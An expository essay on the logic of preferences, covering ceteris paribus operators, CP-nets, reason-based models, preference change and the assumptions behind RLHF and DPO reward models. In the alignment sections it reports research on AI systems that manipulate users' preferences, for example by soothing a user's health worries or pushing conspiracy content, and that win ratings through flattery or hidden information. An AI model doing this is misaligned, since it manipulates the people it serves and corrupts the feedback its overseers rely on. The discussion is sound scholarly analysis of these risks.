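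Sometimes an outcome is alone in its class. Suppose that in one town pay is high, medium or low, that people work days, evenings or nights, and that night jobs all have low pay while other jobs never do. No other kind of job has the same pay or the same hours as a low-paid night job. A preference for higher pay and earlier hours therefore doesn't rank that job against any other, although it is the worst in both respects. Doyle and Wellman suggest including imaginary outcomes to connect the real ones. If we add a low-paid evening job, it is worse than a medium-paid evening job and better than the low-paid night job, so by transitivity the medium-paid evening job is better than the low-paid night job.

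Their definition also shows why it is risky for a planning program to split a goal into parts. Suppose your ranking is both shoes ≻ neither ≻ left only ≻ right only. Having both shoes is better than not having both. But having the left shoe is not better than lacking it, other things being equal, because without the right shoe you would rather have neither. A program that made each shoe a separate goal would wrongly treat you as preferring to have each one, other things being equal.

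### An operator for "equal with respect to Γ"

Van Benthem and colleagues put the things to hold equal into the formula itself. Let Γ be a set of formulas. Two worlds agree on Γ if each formula in Γ is either true in both or false in both. The formula ⟨Γ⟩≽p is true in a world w exactly when there is a world v such that:

- v is at least as good as w,
- v agrees with w on Γ, and
- p is true in v.

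For ⟨Γ⟩≻p, v must be better than w, and for ⟨Γ⟩p the ranking doesn't matter. If Γ is empty, the three operators are the familiar ◇≽, ◇≻ and E.

Suppose you prefer a raincoat to an umbrella but care more about having boots, so that your ranking is raincoat and boots ≻ umbrella and boots ≻ raincoat only ≻ umbrella only. You have only a raincoat. Then ◇≻(you have an umbrella) is true, because an umbrella and boots would be better. But ⟨{you have boots}⟩≻(you have an umbrella) is false, because the alternative must also be one without boots, and having only an umbrella is worse than having only a raincoat.

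The operator can also express some ideas from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no player would do better in another outcome where everyone else's choices are the same.

If Γ is finite, we can translate the operator into the earlier language. For a single formula b:

⟨{b}⟩≽p ↔ (b ∧ ◇≽(b ∧ p)) ∨ (¬b ∧ ◇≽(¬b ∧ p))

The translation for n formulas has 2ⁿ parts like these two, so it soon becomes unreadable. Van Benthem and colleagues therefore gave the operators their own axioms, and proved them complete for finite Γ. Most are the axioms for ◇≽, ◇≻ and E with Γ added. The new ones include:

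| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ⟨Γ⟩b → b, if b is in Γ | Worlds that agree on Γ agree on each formula in it. |
| ⟨Γ′⟩≽p → ⟨Γ⟩≽p, if Γ′ contains all of Γ | Holding more things equal never adds worlds to the comparison. |
| b ∧ ⟨Γ⟩≽(b ∧ p) → ⟨Γ ∪ {b}⟩≽p | If b is true in both worlds, we may add it to what we hold equal. |

They also define preference between propositions by holding equal every basic sentence that neither proposition mentions. This makes von Wright's amplification law a theorem. However, they compare every p-world with every q-world, so a world where p and q are both true would have to be better than itself, which is impossible. If Ada could have both animals, then, she can't prefer a dog to a cat in their sense. They report that transitivity can fail because different comparisons hold different things equal, but their counterexample depends on a world where both of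 the propositions being compared are true. If we follow Halldén and compare "dog without cat" with "cat without dog", transitivity holds between basic sentences, as long as every combination of them is possible.

Seligman and Girard (2011), in *Flexibility in Ceteris Paribus Reasoning*, object that the "other things" in an ordinary preference form an indefinite list, so Γ is typically infinite. In that case no system with finite proofs can derive everything that follows from an infinite set of premises. Their example, adapted to preference, uses infinitely many basic sentences:

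- Each basic sentence is true here and in every better world (two premises for each sentence).
- There is a better world.
- No better world agrees with this one on all the basic sentences.

These premises are inconsistent, because every basic sentence would have to be true in a better world, just as in this one. But any finite set of these premises leaves out some basic sentence, which could be false here and true in the better world. A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, so it can't derive the contradiction.

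A system might still achieve the more modest aim of proving every formula that is true in all models. Seligman and Girard left this problem open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still listed the axiomatisation of infinite sets as open in 2025. Seligman and Girard did find complete axioms for a looser logic, in which two worlds may agree on Γ without counting as equal. They also axiomatised parts of the original logic, including the part where each Γ contains all but finitely many basic sentences, as in von Wright's ceteris paribus condition. The difficulty doesn't affect a program that describes outcomes by a fixed, finite list of features.

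### Storing preferences in a CP-net

A finite list of features can still produce too many outcomes to rank one by one. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ outcomes, so 10 features give 1,024 and 30 give more than a billion. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2004) proposes asking a person, for each feature, which other features affect her preference about it and what she prefers for each combination of their values. Her answers form a CP-net, or "conditional preference network". This is a graph in which each feature has a table of preferences and an arrow from every feature that affects it (its "parents"). If each of 30 yes-or-no features has at most two parents, the tables need at most 120 rows in total.

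Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, and wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Her net has one arrow, from course to wine, and these tables:

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Course | none | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | fish | white ≻ red |
| Wine | meat | red ≻ white |

Each row compares meals that differ in only one feature. We can rank all four meals by changing one feature at a time:

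1. Fish with white ≻ fish with red, because she prefers white with fish.
2. Fish with red ≻ meat with red, because she prefers fish and the wine is the same.
3. Meat with red ≻ meat with white, because she prefers red with meat.

Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, other things being equal, and prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat. Her preferences give the order fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ meat with red ≻ meat with white. Fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right wine, even though she never said that the course matters more than the wine. This is because her preference for fish has to hold when both meals come with red wine. Anyone who would rather have meat with red than fish with red doesn't have that preference and needs a different CP-net (conditional preference network).

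*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) describes such a diner. She prefers fish with white wine and meat with red, and her preferences about wine are the same as before. Her net therefore has arrows in both directions, and both fish with white and meat with red are better than either mismatched meal. An acyclic net, one whose arrows form no cycle, cannot give the same preferences. But cycles of arrows can also produce cycles of preference. If she preferred meat with white wine and fish with red, every meal would be worse than some other meal. Boutilier and colleagues proved that an acyclic net never produces a cycle of preference as long as its tables contain no ties.

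Ties can cause trouble even in an acyclic net. Suppose you don't mind whether your shoes are black or brown, but you want a belt that matches them. If the table for shoes contains a tie, then, all else being equal, changing the shoes makes no difference:

black shoes, black belt ≻ black shoes, brown belt ∼ brown shoes, brown belt ≻ brown shoes, black belt ∼ black shoes, black belt

The first outfit is now better than itself. Your preferences are reasonable, but not minding which shoes you wear doesn't mean that you would change them while keeping the same belt. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using arrows in both directions here, or treating shoes and belt as a single feature with four values.

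### Outcomes that a CP-net leaves unranked

The preferences about jobs form a net with two features and no arrows: high pay ≻ low pay, and short hours ≻ long hours. A well-paid job with short hours is best, and a badly paid job with long hours is worst. The other two jobs, well paid with long hours and badly paid with short hours, are unranked because getting from one to the other requires changing both features, and one of the changes is always for the worse.

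Boutilier and colleagues assume that the person has a complete ranking, which the net describes only partly. One outcome beats another if it is better in every complete ranking that fits the tables. They proved that in an acyclic net this happens exactly when a series of single improvements leads from the worse outcome to the better one. On this assumption, an unranked pair means only that the program lacks information. The person may have a definite preference that nobody asked about or a real gap like Ben's, but the net looks the same either way, so a program that needs to know which it is has to ask her.

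### Finding the best outcome and comparing two

It is easy to find the best outcome in an acyclic net without ties:

1. List the features so that each comes after its parents.
2. Go through the list once, giving each feature the value she prefers given the values already chosen.

For our diner, the procedure chooses fish, then white wine. It works because, whatever meal we start from, each step either improves the meal or leaves it unchanged. It also works if some features are already fixed. If the restaurant has run out of fish, we set the course to meat and the procedure chooses red wine. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of features.

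The procedure can't handle every restriction. If employers offer high pay and short hours separately but never together, the best remaining job is one of the two that the net doesn't rank against each other.

Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder, because a computer may have to search for a series of improvements leading from one to the other. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) credits Carmel Domshlak and Ronen Brafman with proving that the problem is NP-hard even for acyclic nets, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The problem is easier in some cases, such as when every feature is yes-or-no and has at most one parent.

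Goldsmith and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the net may contain cycles, even with yes-or-no features. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the net. Their proof treats a preference such as "white is better than red with fish" like an action that changes red to white and is available only when the course is fish. Looking for a series of improvements is then like looking for a plan that leads from a starting state to a goal. Checking whether a net is consistent, meaning that no outcome is better than itself, is also PSPACE-complete.

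Many applications don't need this comparison. A shop may only want to list products in an order that doesn't contradict the customer's preferences. Boutilier and colleagues showed that for an acyclic net with n features, a program can order m products this way in time proportional to nm². If the net doesn't rank two products against each other, the program may list either first.

### Importance, trade-offs and strength

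We can't tell from a CP-net how much someone prefers fish to meat, or how much worse a meal could get before she chose meat instead. Suppose our diner also wants small glasses for white wine and large ones for red. There are now eight meals, and the net ranks them all except for one pair:

- fish with red wine in small glasses, which has the wrong wine and the wrong glasses, and
- meat with red wine in large glasses, which has only the wrong course.

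Violating the preference for a parent feature is worse than violating the preference for one feature that depends on it, but the tables don't determine whether it is also worse than violating two less important preferences. Boutilier and colleagues make this point with a net of the same shape.

One remedy is an extension called TCP-nets, which lets users say that one feature matters more than another. If a user says that pay matters more than hours, higher pay is better even if the hours are worse, all else being equal. This ranks the two remaining jobs. But if pay can take many values, one extra dollar would outweigh any increase in hours. Importance statements also give users new ways to contradict themselves. Comparing outcomes gets no easier in general, because every CP-net is a TCP-net with no importance statements.

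Another remedy is to replace the rankings in the tables with numbers and add them up, as Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Brafman did in UCP-networks. If fish scores 4, the right wine for the course 3, and the right glasses for the wine 2, the fish meal in the unranked pair totals 4 and the meat meal 5, so the diner prefers the meat. If fish scores 6, she prefers the fish. Both sets of numbers fit the original tables, but a score below 3 for fish would not, because meat with red wine would then score higher than fish with red wine.

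Comparing two outcomes now takes only a little arithmetic, and the numbers can express trade-offs and strength of preference. But someone has to supply them, and the reason for using CP-nets was that most users can't give much more than simple rankings. The numbers also rank outcomes that the user can't compare, as a reward model's scores do.

A lexicographic tree stores preferences without numbers. The most important feature is at the top, and the order of the features below it may depend on its value. To compare two outcomes, we go down the tree to the first feature on which they differ and choose the outcome with the preferred value of that feature. This is fast and ranks every pair, but no number of smaller advantages can outweigh a more important one, as with the buyer who chose cars by safety first. Any acyclic CP-net without ties is consistent with at least one lexicographic ranking.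 If a program uses such a ranking to complete the diner's net, it will put the fish meal above the meat meal, although she never said she preferred it.

### Evidence from applications

The best-documented application in Boutilier and colleagues' paper is a system for displaying multimedia documents. A document's author uses an acyclic CP-net to specify how its parts should appear together. In the paper's example, a medical record has six parts, such as scans and a doctor's notes, which can appear in 432 combinations, but the doctor's preferences take up only 13 table rows. At first the system hides the CT scan and shows a processed version of the X-ray. If a reader zooms in on part of the scan, the system fixes that choice, finds the best arrangement of the rest, and shows the ordinary X-ray and a summary of the notes.

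Boutilier and colleagues say that acyclic nets were effective and natural in this system and in related work on web pages, and that they found it hard to think of reasonable nets with cycles in other areas. Their experience building such systems is useful evidence, but it isn't a measured comparison with other methods. They also mention Active Buyer's Guide, a commercial service that asked shoppers for ceteris paribus preferences. This suggests that ordinary users can answer such questions, although the service's questions were unconditional and it also asked for some rough quantitative information.

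The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that CP-nets have shown significant value in recommendation systems and product configuration. It cites work up to 2023 but gives no measurements. So the evidence that CP-nets can store preferences compactly and let a machine find the best outcome quickly is much stronger than the evidence that people are happier with the results.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) also uses CP-nets to represent what someone ought to do after breaking a rule. The approach suits the AI assistant that handles customer data, whose duties have the same structure as the diner's preferences. Not disclosing the data is better than disclosing them, and notifying the owner is better than not doing so after a disclosure but worse otherwise. Changing one feature at a time gives the ranking we assumed earlier. The three conditional duties alone didn't settle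 the order of the two middle worlds, a reported leak and a false alarm. The CP-net ranks the reported leak lower, because "don't disclose, all else being equal" also covers the case where the owner gets a notice either way. Designers who consider a false alarm worse would have to write a different net, even though they accept the same three duties.

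## How do preferences depend on reasons, and what happens when they change?

The tables in a CP-net record what a person prefers, but not why. Von Wright called a preference intrinsic if it is simply a matter of liking, and extrinsic if the person has a reason for it. In his example, someone may prefer claret to hock because she likes the taste, or because claret is better for her health. The ranking is claret ≻ hock either way, but news that hock is healthier would reverse only the preference based on health.

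### Putting reasons beneath the ranking

Logicians have built "two-layer" models, which contain both a person's reasons and the ranking that follows from them. In Fenrong Liu's version, the reasons are a list of properties in order of importance, called a priority base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a house buyer who cares most about a low price, then about quality, then about the neighbourhood. If two houses are cheap and neither is well built, she prefers the one in a good neighbourhood. An expensive house would rank below both, even if it were well built and in a good neighbourhood, because price comes first.

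A priority base therefore has the same weakness as a lexicographic tree. But unlike a bare ranking of the houses the buyer has visited, it lets us work out which property decided each comparison and rank houses she has never seen. Liu also allows priorities that are not ranked against each other. If the buyer can't say whether quality matters more than the neighbourhood, she may have a preferential gap between two cheap houses, one well built in a bad area and the other badly built in a good area.

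Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013) explain how a person's preferences can change while her underlying evaluations stay the same. In their model, only some properties are "salient", meaning that they motivate her at the time. She compares two options by comparing the sets of salient properties they have, and her ranking of these sets never changes. Suppose that a burger is tasty, a salad is healthy, and she ranks {healthy} above {tasty} and {tasty} above having neither property. If only taste is salient, she prefers the burger. If she then sees a poster about heart disease and health becomes salient too, she prefers the salad.

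The model rules out some changes. If neither meal is locally grown, a poster about local food can't affect her preference between them, because each meal's set of salient properties stays the same. But if we can wait to see what she prefers before choosing which properties were salient, we can explain almost any reversal. We therefore need independent evidence about what people notice.

*Preference Based on Reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2012) uses a separate utility scale for each kind of reason. To compare p with q, the agent imagines a situation where p is true and little else differs from her own, and does the same for q. She then compares the two situations on the relevant scale. Let p be that she installs a fire alarm, and let scale 1 measure safety and scale 2 money. Then p ≻₁ ¬p and ¬p ≻₂ p are both true, without contradiction. Whether she prefers the alarm overall depends on a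 further scale that takes both reasons into account. The basic logic doesn't determine how to combine them, so she might average the two scores or use the lower one.

Reasons can also apply to other reasons in this logic. If low-power cars are cheaper than others, you have a financial reason to want a low-power car to be the safer choice for you. Osherson and Weinstein write this as (p ≻₁ ⊤) ≻₂ ⊤, where p means that you buy a low-power car, ≻₁ concerns safety, ≻₂ concerns money, and ⊤ is a sentence that is always true and roughly stands for your present situation. A single ranking cannot express this. But because each scale consists of numbers, any two options must be comparable on it. Osherson and Weinstein suggest replacing the numbers with arbitrary relations for more generality.

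### Changing a ranking

In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four ways preferences can change. Revision adds a preference and contraction removes one, while addition and subtraction change which options are available.

Revision can have more than one reasonable result. Ada ranked her evenings concert ≻ film ∼ play ≻ home. Suppose she comes to think that staying at home is at least as good as the film. She could raise home, which gives concert ≻ film ∼ play ∼ home, or lower the film, which gives concert ≻ play ≻ film ∼ home. Hansson proposed keeping the new ranking as similar to the old one as possible. But both rankings change two pairwise comparisons, so counting changes doesn't settle which she should adopt.

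Johan van Benthem and Liu (2007) treated changes as operations on a ranking of worlds. Suppose that a traveller's ranking is beach ≻ mountains ≻ city, that she can reach only the mountains by train, and that a friend wants her to go by train (p). Three operations give different results:

| Operation | What it does | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, ♯p | Removes every judgement that a world without p is at least as good as a world with p | beach ≻ city and mountains ≻ city, with a gap between beach and mountains |
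| Adding links | Makes every world with p at least as good as every world without it, and keeps all earlier judgements | beach ∼ mountains ≻ city |
| Radical upgrade, ⇑p | Puts every world with p above every world without it, and keeps the order within each group | mountains ≻ beach ≻ city |

A suggestion removes her objection to the train without making her prefer it. But if the beach and the mountains had been equally good, each would have been at least as good as the other. The suggestion would have removed only the judgement that the beach is at least as good as the mountains, so she would now prefer the mountains.

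Suggestions can create gaps, but they never make a transitive ranking intransitive. Suppose that suggesting p removes A ≽ C but keeps A ≽ B and B ≽ C. Then p is false in A and true in C. If p is true in B, the suggestion would have removed A ≽ B, and if p is false in B, it would have removed B ≽ C. Adding links, however, can make a transitive ranking intransitive. For example, if the city were also reachable by train, it would become at least as good as the beach, and the beach would still be at least as good as the mountains, but the city would still be worse than the mountains.

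A program can work out what will be true after a suggestion without building the new ranking. If q contains no preference operators, then:

[♯p]◇≽q ↔ (¬p ∧ ◇≽q) ∨ ◇≽(p ∧ q)

The left side means that after the suggestion, q is true in some world at least as good as this one. Suppose the traveller is in the mountains, and q means that she goes to the beach. Before the suggestion, ◇≽q is true because the beach is better. On the right side, ¬p is false because she came by train, and no world has both the train and the beach. The right side is therefore false, so ◇≽q is false after the suggestion. Van Benthem and Liu used laws like this one to give complete axioms for such operations.

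### Changing the priorities

Some changes to a priority base correspond exactly to these operations. Putting "by train" at the top of the list has the same effect as a radical upgrade. Adding it beside the existing priorities, without ranking it against them, has the same effect as a suggestion.

Deleting a priority, by contrast, corresponds to no operation on worlds definable in this kind of logic, according to a 2011 result by Liu cited in the encyclopedia. For example, suppose one buyer cares about price first and quality second, while another cares only about price. Both prefer a cheap, well-built house to an expensive, badly built one. Then both inherit enough money to stop caring about price. The first buyer still prefers the well-built house, but the second is now indifferent. Their rankings were the same before the change and differ after it, so no rule that uses only the old ranking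 and the facts about the houses can give the right result for both.

### Learning something new

A change in beliefs can also change a preference. Jérôme Lang and Leendert van der Torre (2008) describe someone who wants to eat some sushi until he learns that it contains old fish. His reasons need not have changed, since he may always have ranked fresh sushi above no sushi, and no sushi above old sushi. A two-layer model can represent this by changing his beliefs about the sushi's properties while keeping his priorities the same.

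Lang and van der Torre propose eight postulates about such changes. One of them is that if you desire something and then learn that you have it, you still desire it. For example, someone who wants to be wealthy still wants this after learning that they are wealthy. This seems right if desiring wealth means ranking situations with wealth above situations without it. But it fails in Jeffrey's decision theory if desiring wealth means valuing being wealthy above your present situation, because the two have the same value once you are certain that you are wealthy.

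Another postulate is that only unexpected news can change a preference. This is doubtful if "expected" means probable. Suppose fresh sushi is worth 10 to you, old sushi −100 and no sushi 0, and you think the fish is 90 percent likely to be fresh. Eating the sushi has an expected value of −1, so you prefer not to eat it. If you then learn that the fish is fresh, as you expected, the value of eating it rises to 10 and your preference reverses.

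### When an AI system changes the preferences

An AI system that talks to people or recommends things to them can change both their beliefs and their priorities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant's goal is to satisfy her preferences, it is unclear whether it should satisfy her earlier or her present ones.

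The problem is worse if the assistant can influence what she wants. Suppose developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content and approves of what the assistant did, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues represent such cases with a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob's original preferences are against ever seeing them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to decide which of his preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, including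 these four:

| How the designers evaluate the system | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|
| By his preferences at each moment | Always show him conspiracy theories, if the interaction lasts more than two steps |
| By his initial preferences | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already is one |
| By his final preferences | Show him conspiracy theories, even in a single step |
| By requiring that none of his possible preferences rank the policy below doing nothing | Do nothing |

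The momentary standard leads to manipulation because only the first conspiracy theory Bob sees scores −100. Each later one scores 100 because his preferences have changed. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to this standard. The usual way of training chatbots is closer to using final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get better ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

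Following someone's initial preferences can leave them unhappy, though it may seem safer because the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

Making the system consider only the near future doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a short-sighted system chooses it and a more far-sighted one may not. Some other kinds of influence bring gains only over a long period, so a system that looks further ahead has more reason to use them.

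Carroll and colleagues also point out that people can judge the same reward scores very differently when the story behind them changes. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up running, which he dreads at first and later loves. Many people would now approve of the influence, even with the same scores as before. The reward functions represent the change in his preferences, but not whether they changed for a good reason.

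In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran argue that AI systems inevitably influence preferences, so designers should control this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They base this on the claims that people have preferences at several levels, from momentary urges to lasting values, that these preferences change, and that interaction helps to form them. They cite, among other evidence, an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what an algorithm showed people altered the emotions they expressed. This is evidence that such systems can influence people on a large scale, but it bears more directly on expressed emotions than on preferences.

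Kanwal and Tran would have a system maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between her urges, goals and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she must not regret the outcome too much when she looks back.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far or too fast from how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
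- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

These constraints would help in the case of the woman with health problems. Epistemic integrity forbids the assistant to reassure her with falsehoods about her diet. But if it only draws her attention away from her health, she may have no false beliefs, and no regrets either, because reflective endorsement relies on her final preferences. Coherence and bounded influence could still limit what the assistant does, but only if designers can measure her preferences and choose suitable limits, which Kanwal and Tran leave to future research. They also acknowledge that a baseline of minimal intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences already come from addiction or discrimination,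 since she may need help to change them.

### Are preferences the wrong foundation?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems, even apart from the risk of manipulation. They criticise four theses that they think most alignment research partly assumes:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility or reward function that represents their preferences.
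2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Some of their objections are familiar, such as that people have preferential gaps and that Markov rewards can't express every goal. Their more basic objection is that "preference" is a thin concept. It means only that someone considers one thing better than another, whereas "honest", "helpful" and "healthy" also describe what is good about a thing. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system needs to understand such concepts to predict what people would want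 in unfamiliar situations. They also object that expected utility theory gives no guidance about which preferences are morally acceptable.

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms for its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good general-purpose assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, help her make hard choices without pretending to know the answer, respect her values as well as her immediate requests, and refuse to harm others. This description is sensible but leaves some cases open. When the woman with health problems asks for fast food, her long-standing concern for her health gives the assistant a reason to hesitate. But she may have changed her mind, and a good assistant should also let people's values change.

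Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extended the criticism from AI systems to institutions such as companies and markets in *Full-Stack Alignment* (December 2025). They object that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to family pressure. Rankings also make a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. If one group values free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another wants limits because speech can threaten people's safety, their opposite rankings omit the reasons they could discuss.

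Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what would count as improving it. They don't think writing values in ordinary language is enough, because an instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

In one existing method, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, and they may mention kindness or compassion. This can reveal values that people on both sides share, though they may still disagree about what the girl should do. A question about preferences would divide them into those who want ChatGPT to recommend keeping the baby and those who want it to recommend an abortion. Edelman and colleagues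 admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical, and Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal doesn't explain how to train a system to follow them.

The criticism does apply to much current research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, reports that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

### What defenders can reply

One reply is that a system should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed, instead of the ones they express. This works well for the sushi example, because the man wouldn't want the sushi if he knew about the fish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but object that not every change in preferences comes from learning something. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to value different things without having been mistaken before.

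Economists and philosophers have proposed other ways to correct preferences, such as ignoring choices that people make because of addiction, or giving weight to what they want to want. Edelman and colleagues answer that we can't decide what counts as addiction or full information without judging what is good for people, and that preferences don't supply these judgements. This is a good argument against relying on preferences alone, but thick models depend on similar judgements. For instance, one approach that Edelman and colleagues describe doesn't count acquiring wealth as a value because it is only a means to other things, and some people would disagree.

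Defenders can also point to how much the critics concede. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other. They also think that people who compare a chatbot's outputs during training mostly judge which one better meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than which one they personally prefer. If so, developers can keep collecting these comparisons and treat them as evidence about that standard, which would change how they interpret the data more than how they use it.

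It would make a larger difference for an assistant that works with someone for years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving such a system a different reward function for each context, but if it adds up rewards across contexts, it has an incentive to persuade the user to give it easier tasks. They suggest adapting Thornley's proposal for shutdown, so that the system has complete preferences within each sequence of contexts but none between different sequences, though they say it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale. This design is still based on preferences, but it no longer assumes they are complete.

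Two-layer models also address part of the criticism. With a priority base, we can distinguish the woman who puts her career first out of ambition from the one who does so to please her family, because their lists contain different properties. With Osherson and Weinstein's separate scales, we can record a conflict between safety and cost without hiding it in a single number.

But these models place few restrictions on what can be a reason. "Recommended by the app" could be at the top of someone's priority base, and an advertiser could make a property salient in Dietrich and List's model. Osherson and Weinstein explicitly leave morality aside. Any of the three models would represent a concept like "helpful" as a property or a scale, and someone would still have to explain how to apply it. A two-layer model of Bob could record that he prefers conspiracy theories because the system kept showing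 them to him, but the model's designers would still have to decide that this is a bad reason.

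## What does a system trained on human comparisons assume about preferences?

Developers usually turn annotators' comparisons into scores in the same way, whether annotators express their own preferences or judge which answer is more helpful. Developers assume that every answer has a score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other. This assumption makes the modelled preferences complete and transitive, and also determines whose view prevails when annotators disagree.

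### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to treat a cold. The chatbot writes two answers, and an annotator marks the better one. Developers collect many records, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. They then train a reward model on them, usually a language model with an extra part that outputs a single number. Let r(A) be the number it gives answer A.

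The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these scores to choices:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that someone prefers A is 50 percent. If A's score is 1 higher, the probability is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. When an annotator has chosen A, the penalty is −log P(A ≻ B), which is 0.31 if the model's probability for A was 73 percent and 1.31 if it was only 27 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes this method as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for utilities measured by lotteries.

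The developers then train the chatbot to maximise the average score of its answers minus a penalty. The penalty is β times a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Let π₀(A) be the probability that the chatbot gave answer A before this training, and π(A) the probability afterwards. The chatbot that best meets the RLHF objective satisfies

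π(A) = π₀(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(A) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. We can therefore put the chatbot's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. For example, if β is 1 and training doubles A's probability but leaves B's unchanged, the formula predicts that people prefer A to B by 2 to 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that DPO still assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

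### What the formula builds in

The odds of A over B are P(A ≻ B) divided by P(B ≻ A), which the formula makes equal to exp(r(A) − r(B)). Odds therefore multiply:

exp(r(A) − r(C)) = exp(r(A) − r(B)) × exp(r(B) − r(C))

If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1, or in 80 percent of judgements, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. The formula builds in three assumptions:

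- People can compare every pair of answers. If they split evenly, the two answers get equal scores, whether people find them equally good, can't rank them, or disagree.
- Preferences contain no cycles, as in any ranking by numbers.
- An answer has one score, whatever the other answer is and whoever is judging.

These assumptions are stronger than completeness and transitivity. If A beat C by 3 to 1 in the example, the order would still be A, B, C, but no scores would fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact condition. Scores that fit exist if and only if the logarithms of the odds for each pair add up to zero around every loop of answers.

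Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the multiplication rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The rule worked well for unrelated models but not for closely related ones. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the votes that weren't ties, while the rule predicted 60.3 percent from their results against other models. A likely reason is that similar models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more reliably, whereas a choice between very different models is partly a matter of taste. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. The test used results averaged over many prompts, and Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether the rule fails in the same way for individual answers.

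### When annotators disagree

Suppose that three equally large groups of annotators rank three answers as follows:

- A ≻ B ≻ C
- B ≻ C ≻ A
- C ≻ A ≻ B

Even if every annotator's preferences are transitive, two thirds of the annotators can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. By the multiplication rule, the first two majorities imply that A beats C by 4 to 1, but A loses to C by 2 to 1. If the annotators compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, because each wins one comparison and loses another by the same margin. The reward model then predicts an even split for every pair, as it would if the annotators had chosen at random.

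The result also depends on which pairs the annotators compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the scores fit those comparisons perfectly and put A first. The model then predicts that 80 percent prefer A to C, when two thirds actually prefer C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the paradox to make the same point about RLHF.

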